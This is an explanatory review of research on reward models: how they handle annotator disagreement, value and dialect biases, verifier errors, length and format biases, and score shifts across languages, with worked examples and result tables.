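Zhang and colleagues found little sign that reward models give closer scores to two responses when annotators are divided over them, although the formula for an even split predicts this. They trained one reward model by regression on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. On new pairs, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed which was better, 1.34 where they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 where most called the pair a tie.

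These averages measure the distance between the two scores, regardless of which response the annotators preferred, so they are positive unless every difference is zero. Even a reward model with purely random errors would have a positive average. A better test is whether a small difference in score helps to identify pairs on which annotators disagreed. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing. For six reward models that output single scores, including two large ones from Skywork and Nvidia, it was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

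Majority voting probably contributes, because developers often combine several annotators' choices into one label before training. If 70 percent of people prefer response A, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will prefer it 84 percent of the time. Training on the majority's choice therefore raises the expected score difference from 0.85 to 1.64. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual choice. On MultiPref, this lowered average confidence on agreed pairs from 79 to 67 percent, but it also lowered confidence on ties, and the new model was no better at identifying divided pairs.

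Annotators also aren't evenly split on many diverging pairs. If three out of four annotators prefer the longer response, a reward model that implies a 75 percent preference for it is correct, even though the pair counts as diverging. The results show that a developer can't use a small gap between scores to find contested prompts, but they don't show that every large gap on such a prompt is an error.

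### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model could instead predict how much people's judgements of a response vary. This variation is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, because more judgements of the same kind would not remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. In its simplest form, the model outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve of scores for each response.

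Zhang and colleagues extended this approach by using annotators' ratings of how much better one response was than the other. Their model treats the difference between two responses' scores as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation σ, where μ_A and μ_B are the responses' mean scores. Draws between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, draws from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger draws as significant preferences. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the probability of each label matches the share of annotators who chose it.

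If both responses in a pair have the same mean score and σ is 0.5, the model predicts that 68 percent of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If σ is 2 instead, it predicts 20 percent ties and 45 percent significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

On HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give a response each of the five ratings. They then multiplied the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is 0.25 for the answer at the start of this section that split annotators evenly, and zero for the answer that everyone rated 3.

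| Reward model | MultiPref: picks preferred response | MultiPref: finds divided pairs | HelpSteer2: picks preferred response | HelpSteer2: finds divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Share of each rating | | | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The columns for preferred responses give accuracy, and those for divided pairs give the area under the ROC curve. The best distributional models raise this area by about 0.16 with little or no loss of accuracy. They are still weak detectors of disagreement, because an area of 0.648 means they rate a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one only about 65 percent of the time.

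The method may work better for finding the most divisive prompts than for classifying every pair. Zhang and colleagues applied the model that predicts ratings to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and averaged each prompt's divisiveness score over responses from five language models. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. For 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified.

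A bell curve poorly describes ratings split between 1 and 5, because it peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a technique from image generation. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a score, and repeating this many times gives a distribution that can have several peaks. On data with repeated human ratings, the multiple peaks were more pronounced where people disagreed more.

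#### When disagreement lowers the score on purpose

A developer with such a model can choose which point of the distribution to use as the score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the 1st percentile, a very pessimistic choice. For a bell curve, this is about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. If two responses both have a mean of 3, the one with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about 1.8, and the one with a standard deviation of 2 scores about −1.7.

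They used it against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Their training data mixed choices based on helpfulness with choices based on harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. When they used the mean of the distribution as the score, a harmful response scored higher than a safe one on 32.1 percent of jailbreak prompts. The pessimistic score reduced this to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent.

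With this kind of scoring, contested prompts will tend to score low by design. A developer who filters by mean reward would then remove many of them, so it matters how a published reward model turns its distribution into a score.

### Whose values the scores reflect

A reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks one answer first even when people disagree about which is best. Its ranking may reflect the annotators' majority view, but it may also come from the language model the developers started with.

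Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama models favored words about personal achievement, such as "success", more than those built on Google's Gemma models, which favored words about relationships, such as "love", more. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preferences in the same way, and it was already present in the original language models before any training on preferences. One-word answers are unusual, so it is unclear how much this affects the scores of ordinary responses.

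*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with American opinion surveys. For each survey question, Elle converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measured how close they were to the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well the scores matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

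The overall match depends partly on how spread out a reward model's scores are, because the conversion turns large differences into percentages near 0 and 100, and small ones into nearly equal percentages. The conversion also cancels any prompt offset, so these results show which opinions score higher than others, but not whether political questions get low scores in general.

Reward models that do well on standard benchmarks aren't necessarily less biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models with sentences that either followed or contradicted a stereotype. Leading models tended to give higher scores to sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race or religion, but lower scores to those that contradicted stereotypes about gender or professions. Across 24 models, benchmark scores correlated positively with avoiding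 racial stereotypes (rank correlation 0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

Some apparent differences in values came from the wording of the prompt. On a test of which of two situations was more pleasant, five reward models were right 42 to 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69 and 79 percent.

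What counts as a good answer also depends on culture. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models could pick the culturally appropriate response out of four for each of ten cultures. The best reward models did worst on questions about values, which came from an international survey, and results on these questions varied most between cultures.

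These problems persist even when prompts say what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models with four responses to the same task, each in a different style, and prompts that each called for one of the four. For instance, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation suited to teenagers. The best model picked the right response only 49 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. Since each prompt specified the preference, disagreement between users can't account for most of these mistakes.

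### Whether contested prompts score lower

No study appears to have compared the mean rewards of contested and uncontested prompts. The research on politics, morality and culture measures which response scores higher, not how high the scores are overall.

The closest evidence concerns prompts from different groups of people. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields. They had eight reward models score each abstract as a response to a request to write an abstract for a paper with the same title. Average scores differed significantly between fields for every reward model, and the high- and low-scoring fields were similar for most of them. These differences are unjustified if the abstracts are equally good across fields, which Song and colleagues assume but nobody checked.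 An abstract in economics also isn't obviously more contested than one in physics.

Dialect also affects the level of scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate benchmark texts into African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. All 17 reward models they tested gave the translated responses lower scores on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. With texts that people had written in the dialect and then translated into mainstream English, some reward models scored the dialect lower and others scored it higher. Clumsy translation may therefore explain part of the first result. The tests show that scores can fall for reasons related to who is speaking, though neither test measures disagreement.

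*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The scores of six reward models followed the average human rating much less closely on responses with high disagreement. This could happen even if the reward models judged those responses just as well as the others. When ratings are spread over the whole scale, their average is usually close to the middle, so the averages differ less between responses and correlations with them tend to be weaker.

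A direct test should be possible with existing data. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so a researcher could take HelpSteer2 responses with the same average rating and check whether those with more varied ratings get lower reward model scores. Without matching on the average, contested prompts might score lower because people like the answers less.

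### What filtering removes

A developer who drops contested prompts removes the examples that could teach the policy how to handle disagreement. From these examples, the policy might learn to ask what the user meant by an ambiguous request or answer it under several interpretations, and to describe the main positions on a political question or decline to take sides. Users will still send such prompts, and the policy's behaviour will then depend on the rest of its training.

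Many developers nevertheless remove divided judgements because they consider them too noisy to train on. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trains a reward model for role-playing chatbots, treats the subjectivity of such judgements as a source of noise. It rewrites the pairs that are least clear-cut according to its model, for example by making the rejected response less fluent. This gives each pair an obvious winner but removes the hard choice it originally contained.

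There is a good argument for removing labels on which annotators disagree. If annotators split two against two, DPO will push the policy towards an answer chosen arbitrarily. Errors also contribute to 14 to 24 percent of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified. And some disagreement has little to do with values. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studies training in which AI judges score answers against written criteria, and answers on which they disagree are left out. In the inspected cases, the criteria were explicit, and the judges disagreed only about how strictly to apply them.

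*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) argues instead that reward models should use differences in preference as information. It tested seven reward models on subjective everyday tasks, where they matched people's choices only 60 to 69 percent of the time. The same models scored between 59 and 84 percent on a benchmark with mostly right and wrong answers, so being better at recognising correct answers made little difference to predicting people's choices.

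The argument about noise applies more to the label than to the prompt. A developer can discard an unreliable choice between two answers and still use the prompt if something else determines which answers to reward. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does this for political requests. A judge model compares each response with a left-wing and a right-wing example and rates its slant from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. It also rates helpfulness from 0 to 2, so that the policy can't score well by avoiding the question. Someone still had to choose balance as the goal, and that choice is contested, but the rule is written down, so others can criticise it.

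## The reward model misjudges good answers

The reward model can also give low scores to a policy's answers that most readers would agree are good. Dropping the prompt then removes a useful example from the training set, but keeping it may push the policy towards worse answers.

### One wrong score or ten

The reward model can make a whole prompt look bad only by underrating most of the sampled answers, and only some kinds of error do that. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers that mark answers right or wrong. An error is random if, among equally correct answers, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. A systematic error, such as a blind spot, does depend on them. For example, the verifier might reject correct answers in a certain format.

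Random errors largely cancel out in the mean reward, but not in the lowest score. If the reward model scores every response to a prompt 2 points too low, the mean will also be 2 points too low, however many responses the developer samples.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers can measure how often a reward model rejects correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2 percent of correct answers and accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong ones. A reward model outputs numbers, so these rates depend on the cutoff for accepting an answer, and a lower cutoff would reject fewer correct answers. If the rejections were random, ten correct answers to the same question would all be rejected about once in 12,000 questions, since 0.392¹⁰ ≈ 0.00009. Even a high error rate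 will therefore rarely make all the good answers to a prompt score low, unless the errors are concentrated on the same prompts.

There is some evidence that grading errors cluster by prompt. For programs that compare a final answer with a key, one study in the survey found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight answers to the same question. The correlation would be 0 if the failures were independent and 1 if the answers always failed or passed together. Gupta and Joshi caution that the shared difficulty of the question may explain part of it. Another study tested a verifier that has no reference answer. The verifier rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest quarter.

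So false alarms and real difficulty can both lower a prompt's score at the same time. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 30 percent of the time and an easy one 90 percent of the time. Ignoring any wrong answers it accepts, this verifier would pass about 15 percent of the answers to the hard problem and 89 percent of the answers to the easy one. The first problem is indeed harder, but false alarms cut its measured success rate to about half the true rate.

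False low scores are sometimes less common than false high ones. On 500 competition problems, a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. An audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected found that 38.5 percent were correct. These mostly differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to have a small model recheck the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies reached 54.5 with this remedy and 51.8 without it.

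### Shifted scores and reversed order

A blind spot in the reward model can lower the scores of all the answers to a prompt, or of only the good ones. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question about converting a recipe to grams. Two are right but give no explanation, and two are wrong but neatly explained.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 |
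| Reward model takes 2 points off every answer | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| Reward model takes 4 points off unexplained answers | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

A filter on mean reward treats the two errors alike, but they have opposite effects on training. The first works like a prompt offset. DPO would still choose a right answer over a wrong one, so the only harm comes from dropping the prompt. With the second, DPO would train the policy to prefer wrong answers, so dropping the prompt is better than training on these scores.

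A policy can sometimes learn a task even when the reward model rejects some correct answers. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models first stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic. They became about as accurate as models trained with a correct verifier, but took longer. They could learn because some of their answers lacked the mark and earned a reward. If the verifier had rejected every answer to a question, the models could not have learned from that question. A filter that removes low-scoring prompts before training also prevents the policy from recovering in this way on those prompts.

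### Length, format and style

The best-known cause of these misjudgments is answer length. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 reward models on about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Five of the reward models did worse than guessing on votes where the shorter answer won. One of them, Starling-RM-34B, agreed with only 39 percent of those votes, compared with 63 percent of all votes.

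Some drop is reasonable, because length helps predict what people prefer. Always picking the longer answer agrees with about 60 percent of all votes, and a reward model that uses length will be wrong more often when the shorter answer won. The size of the drop varies a lot between models. ArmoRM, the reward model in the R.I.P. experiments, went from 61 to 57 percent, while Nemotron-4-340B did slightly better when the shorter answer had won.

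Wording also affects the score. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers trained a policy against a reward model that scores individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared. Presumably, an equally good answer in different words would also have scored lower.

*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The task was to write a program that converts a fraction to a decimal, with any repeating digits in brackets. One correct program got a low score, apparently because it packed several operations into one line and was hard to read. A wrong program, which mixed up two valid methods and put the bracket in the wrong place, got a high score.

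### Answers that the reward model can't check

A reward model often needs nearly as much knowledge to recognise a correct answer as the policy needed to write it. Frick and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers by the same language model to the same question. Nine leading reward models of 2024 picked the correct one 63 to 79 percent of the time in competition mathematics, but only 53 to 59 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 50 percent.

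Generative reward models write out their reasons, so readers can see what they checked. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models compare responses and list up to five reasons for each verdict. Even the best models listed only about 40 percent of the reasons human experts gave.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same response as the expert. The reasons o3 gave included the actual length of the advertisements and the missing product name in the other response. The reasons o3-mini gave included the use of emojis and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and none of them matched the expert's. A judge that relies on such a heading could mark down a response that keeps to the limit but has no such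 heading.

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with a reward for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. These judges were 3 and 7 points more accurate on two benchmarks than judges trained on verdicts alone, so at least part of the problem is how developers train judges.

### Answers scored with little regard to the prompt

A score can also depend too much on the response and too little on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from a reward model's training data and replaced their prompt with others chosen at random. The difference between the two responses' scores changed little, even though the responses had been written for a different prompt. Mao and colleagues point out that different training examples usually contain different responses, so a reward model can fit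 many of them by learning what preferred responses look like, regardless of the prompt.

They divide the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

The prompt-free reward, r_free, depends only on the response y. The prompt-related reward, r_related, depends on both the prompt x and the response. (A prompt offset is different again, because it depends only on the prompt.) In practice the method splits the difference between two responses' scores. Let Δ(x) be the score of response A minus that of response B when the prompt is x. The prompt-free part of the difference is the number d for which

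average over prompts of sigmoid(Δ(x) − d) = 0.5

Once d is subtracted, the reward model favours neither response on average. The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce these two responses. A computer finds d by trial and error within a bounded range.

A plain average of Δ(x) would be simpler, but one extreme prompt could dominate it. Suppose A beats B by 8 points on one prompt and loses by 1 point on each of three others, all with equal weight. The plain average is 1.25, which suggests that A is better in general. The formula gives d ≈ −0.31, which slightly favors B, as do three of the four prompts. The prompt-related difference on the first prompt is then 8 − (−0.31) = 8.31.

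Mao and colleagues use d to decide which pairs to train on. At each step they set aside the pairs whose prompt-free difference strongly favours the chosen response, and concentrate on the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, an older benchmark.

| Training data and size of reward model | Ordinary training | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen in 80% of pairs, 1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
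| Extra pairs with reversed preferences, 1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| Standard data, 7B | 55 | 64 |
| Standard data, 8B | 63 | 72 |

The second row is the clearest test of whether the reward model uses the prompt. Mao and colleagues copied many of the pairs, added an instruction to be as short or as long as possible, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses to match. A reward model that uses the prompt can learn from both versions. Ordinary training did worse than it had without the extra pairs (52.0), and the new method nearly made up the difference.

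Prompt-free reward can be correct, since a garbled sentence is bad whatever the question was. It is a mistake when a prompt calls for something that the reward model generally marks down. If a user asks for the capital of Peru in one word, the only good answer is "Lima". A reward model that penalizes short answers will give every correct response a low score, and the prompt will look bad. This may also help explain why, in *Poolwise*, scores still clustered by prompt after a generic instruction had replaced all the prompts. But Mao and colleagues study differences between responses, so their results don't show how often prompt-free reward lowers the scores of all the responses to a prompt.

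### Where the errors are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown by type of task. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The right answers should all outscore the wrong ones, and by more than they differ from each other. The table shows 2025 scores for the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the range for the 21 leading models in the paper.

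| Category | What the right response does | Top model | 21 leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 35.0 to 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 61.7 to 89.8 |
| Ties | Gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 67.2 to 90.6 |
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 67.4 to 87.2 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 to 96.9 |
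| Focus | Stays on the topic of the request | 98.4 | 80.5 to 98.4 |

Reward models are least accurate when a response has to be checked letter by letter or line by line, and most accurate when a glance is enough. Knowledge of the subject also helps. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, those built on a small Qwen model that is strong in mathematics judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

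A reward model makes a wrong pick in this benchmark when it scores a bad response above the good one. Because this depends only on the order of the scores, the table shows where a reward model is likely to confuse good and bad answers, but not which kinds of prompt get scores that are too low overall.

#### Hard and easy prompts

In the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, reward models made mistakes about as often on hard prompts as on easy ones. The 13 models agreed with users on an average of 61.1 percent of hard prompts and 60.7 percent of easy ones, and no model's two figures differed by more than 3 percentage points.

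This result is compatible with the earlier one, even though the verifier rejected half of the correct answers to hard problems, because the two measure different things. Users' votes aren't always right, especially on hard questions, and comparing two answers to the same prompt hides any error that lowers both scores. The comparison of votes therefore gives little reason to trust the level of scores on hard prompts.

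#### High, middle and low scores

Zhang and colleagues have evidence that few low-scoring responses to programming and mathematics problems are good. They had a policy write ten programs for each of 164 programming problems, grouped the programs by reward model score, and ran tests to find the share in each group that worked. Across ten repetitions, the share varied little for groups with high or low scores and more for those in the middle. The pattern was the same for four other sets of programming and mathematics problems.

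A straight line through the groups predicted correctness from the score with an R² of 0.886 for all responses and 0.952 for only the best and worst response to each problem. So a low score generally did go with failure. Because the groups mix responses to different problems, this result also suggests that the absolute level of a score is meaningful, which a comparison within one prompt can't show.

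Both findings look a little stronger than they are. Chance alone makes the middle less stable: in a group of 50 programs, the share that works varies from sample to sample by about 7 percentage points if half of all such programs work, but by about 3 points if 5 percent do. Keeping only the extremes also usually raises R², because a wide range of scores makes any trend easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on the best response and another chosen at random. The policy solved 33.0 percent of programming contest problems, compared with 29.8 percent when trained on all the responses. They attribute the gain to more reliable scores. However, a similar filter also helped in mathematics when the rewards came from an answer key (83.8 against 82.1 percent). An answer key should be about as reliable for one answer as for another, so some of the benefit must come from something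 else, such as sampling several answers per question.

The result is evidence against false alarms where failure is obvious. A reward model can often spot the error when a program crashes or leaves out a case. A condolence letter can't be checked this way, and a low score may just mean that it is short or unusual. Zhang and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for general helpfulness too, because they think responses that are hard for people to judge will also be hard for reward models, but they didn't test this. Their reward models were also trained on the same kind of problem that they then scored, whereas a general dataset mixes many kinds of request, each of which may have its own score offset.

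### Scoring an answer known to be good

The developer can check for a false alarm directly by giving the reward model an answer known to be good, such as a verified solution to a mathematics question or a letter or essay written by an expert. The developer then compares its score with the scores of the policy's answers to the same prompt, which cancels any prompt offset. Someone also has to judge the policy's answers, because the meaning of the good answer's score depends on whether they are good too.

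| Score of the known good answer | Policy's answers, as judged by a person | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the policy's answers | Bad | The scores are right, and the task is hard for the policy |
| Well above the policy's answers | Equally good | The reward model underrates something about the policy's answers, such as their format |
| About the same or lower | Bad | The reward model doesn't recognise a good answer to this prompt |
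| About the same | Equally good | A low offset, or an error that affects all good answers |

The answer "Lima" is an example of the last row. The expert would give the same answer and get the same low score, so no one could detect the reward model's error from the scores.

Experts may also write differently from language models. If an expert's solution is three lines long and the policy's answers fill a page, the reward model may score the policy's answers higher because they are longer. Scoring several versions of the good answer, including one with the same content in the policy's usual style, helps detect this. If the score changes a lot between versions, style is affecting it. A second reward model can't replace the known answer, because it may misjudge the same answers.

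The test takes considerable resources, but a developer can run it on a random sample of the prompts that a filter would remove. If 10 of 50 sampled prompts turn out to be false alarms, the true share is likely between about 11 and 33 percent. The mathematics part of RewardBench 2 resembles this test because it compares a verified answer with wrong ones. However, its prompts are a general selection, and reward models may do considerably worse on prompts that a filter removes for their low scores.

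## The input is unlike the reward model's training data

A reward model can also misjudge an answer because its training data contained nothing similar. Open reward models learn mostly from short texts and widely spoken languages. When a developer uses one to score answers to requests in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, or to questions about a very long document, the scores may be a poor measure of quality.

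An unfamiliar response could score either low or high. Training raises the scores of responses that share features with the chosen ones, and an unfamiliar response may score low because it lacks those features. This makes it plausible to treat a low score as a sign of unfamiliar input, as some researchers do. But the response may also lack the features that training penalises, which would raise its score.

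### The energy score

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a detector. They borrowed the energy score from research on classifiers, such as programs that sort images into categories. A classifier gives each input one number per category, and the number tends to be higher the more the input resembles that category's training examples. If all the numbers are low, the input resembles none of them. For a reward model, two responses to the same prompt take the place of the categories:

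S = −log(exp r₀ + exp r₁)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the scores of the two responses, and a high S is supposed to mean that the input is unfamiliar. S is −2.31 if the responses score 2 and 1, and 0.69 if they score −1 and −2.

The energy score is always within 0.69 of the negative of the higher of the two responses' scores. Using it to find unfamiliar inputs therefore means assuming that a prompt is unfamiliar if even its better response scores low.

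The analogy with classifiers is weak because a reward model's training data include rejected responses. Training pushes their scores down, so a response can be thoroughly familiar and still score low. The energy score also includes the whole prompt offset. In the example above, both responses lost 3 points and S rose by exactly 3, although nothing about the ranking had changed. (Ordinary classifier training leaves the same freedom, and the energy score still works fairly well there, so this is a reason to test the method and not to rule it out.)

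### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested a small English reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries that people had compared. They used software to translate the original texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and assumed that people would still prefer the same summary.

The table shows averages over the three languages. The last column is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) when the energy score is used to detect the translated inputs.

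| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 | |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 | 63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 | 73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 | 77 |

Translating the prompt lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points and improved its calibration, while translating the responses lowered accuracy by between 6 and 7 points and made the model overconfident.

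The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary how strange the text was. At a rate of 25 percent, the words "juryman" and "trombidiid" ended up in a question about whether a relationship could be fixed. Accuracy fell as the rate rose, and altering the responses again reduced it more than altering the prompts. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected.

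When the responses were lightly scrambled, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so calibration got worse. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original English. But good calibration doesn't make the model's choices useful. A reward model that is 50 percent confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it chooses no better than chance. It is also unclear whether people would still prefer the same summary once most of its words are random.

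The translations affected the reward model about as much as scrambling 15 percent of the words. LeVine and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model had seen enough French, German and Spanish to process translated text much like English, in which case these languages were never very unfamiliar.

#### What an AUROC of 63 percent means for a filter

An AUROC of 63 percent means that a randomly chosen input with a translated prompt has a higher energy score than a randomly chosen one with an English prompt 63 percent of the time.

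Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are unfamiliar, and removes the 250 with the highest energy scores. If the energy scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the filter will remove about 40 unfamiliar prompts and 210 familiar ones. Removing 250 prompts at random would remove about 25 unfamiliar ones. About 16 percent of the prompts the filter removes are therefore unfamiliar, compared with 10 percent of the whole set. The filter would remove about 54 of the 100 unfamiliar prompts if its AUROC were 73 percent, and about 60 if it were 77 percent.

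This reward model's scores changed little when the prompts were strange but the responses were normal. For someone filtering prompts, a low reward was therefore a poor sign that a prompt was unfamiliar. This would be expected if much of the score depended on the response alone, as Mao and colleagues later found in other reward models. But the experiment covers one small reward model and one task, and later work on languages found the opposite trend.

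### Unfamiliar languages can raise the score

Reward models are worse at ranking responses in languages other than English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) translated an English benchmark into 23 languages with Google Translate, then checked the translations by hand and removed bad ones. Compared with English, accuracy fell by more than 8 percent on average for reward models that output a score, and by about 3 percent for generative ones. More recent models may lose less accuracy. A newer Skywork reward model tested in *CroCo* (2026) outperformed all the M-RewardBench baselines.

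Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used the same translations in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* to test whether the scores themselves rise or fall, which accuracy doesn't show. Every language has the same prompts and responses, so differences in average score can't come from differences in content. They tested four reward models that output scores and four language models prompted to rate each response from 1 to 5.

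Scores were higher in languages with less training data. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top for the reward models, Western European languages were near the bottom, and English was last. The rank correlation between a language's average reward and its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was −0.81. Translation errors are an unlikely cause, because clumsy translations should score lower.

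A filter based on these scores would depend heavily on the language of the response. When the researchers used the median score as a cutoff on safety prompts, one Skywork model accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. In one example, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of two responses accepts the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, though the model still ranked the better response higher in both languages.

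An energy score would therefore tend to rank these reward models' English inputs as the most unfamiliar. A developer who drops low-scoring prompts from a multilingual dataset may likewise drop too many English prompts. In practice, though, the policy writes its own responses, and they are probably worse in Hindi than in English, which would lower the Hindi scores and offset part of the bias.

Subtracting a separate constant from the scores for each language reduced the differences in acceptance by about 61 percent on average. The rest remained because the spread of scores also varies between languages and the effect of language varies between items. The correction also requires knowing the language. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard language detector labelled 44 percent of the prompts as English.

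#### Whether uncertainty explains the rise

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a reward model has lower standards for text it is unsure about. To measure uncertainty, they used each reward model's underlying language model to calculate how improbable the response was:

surprise = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)]

A token is a word or part of a word, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average reward had a rank correlation of 0.81.

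Surprise, a measure of unfamiliarity, goes with higher scores between languages, but within a single language the more surprising responses in the chat categories mostly scored lower. The language of a response also helped to predict its score after the researchers had accounted for surprise. Both results suggest that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. The comparison within a language is hard to interpret, though, because surprise was summed over tokens and so grows with the length of the response. Reward models also have their own biases about length.

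#### When scores become noise

In languages with very little training data, a reward model may be unable to tell good responses from bad ones. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, all spoken in India. They tested two reward models, including one of the Skywork models that Zhou and colleagues used. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred response in each pair ranged from 44 to 63 percent, and was usually close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

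When a user asked how to hotwire a car, the Skywork model scored the safe Bodo response −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. Across many prompts, the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped heavily in Bodo, but were clearly separate in English and fairly separate in Hindi. The model can therefore still rank Hindi responses, though it tends to score them too high, but its scores for Bodo responses contain little information about quality.

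Ghosal and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the reward model examples of good and bad responses in related languages before the response it had to score. On one dataset, this raised the Skywork model's accuracy in Santali from 44 to 68 percent. At least part of the problem was therefore that the model lacked information that a few examples could supply.

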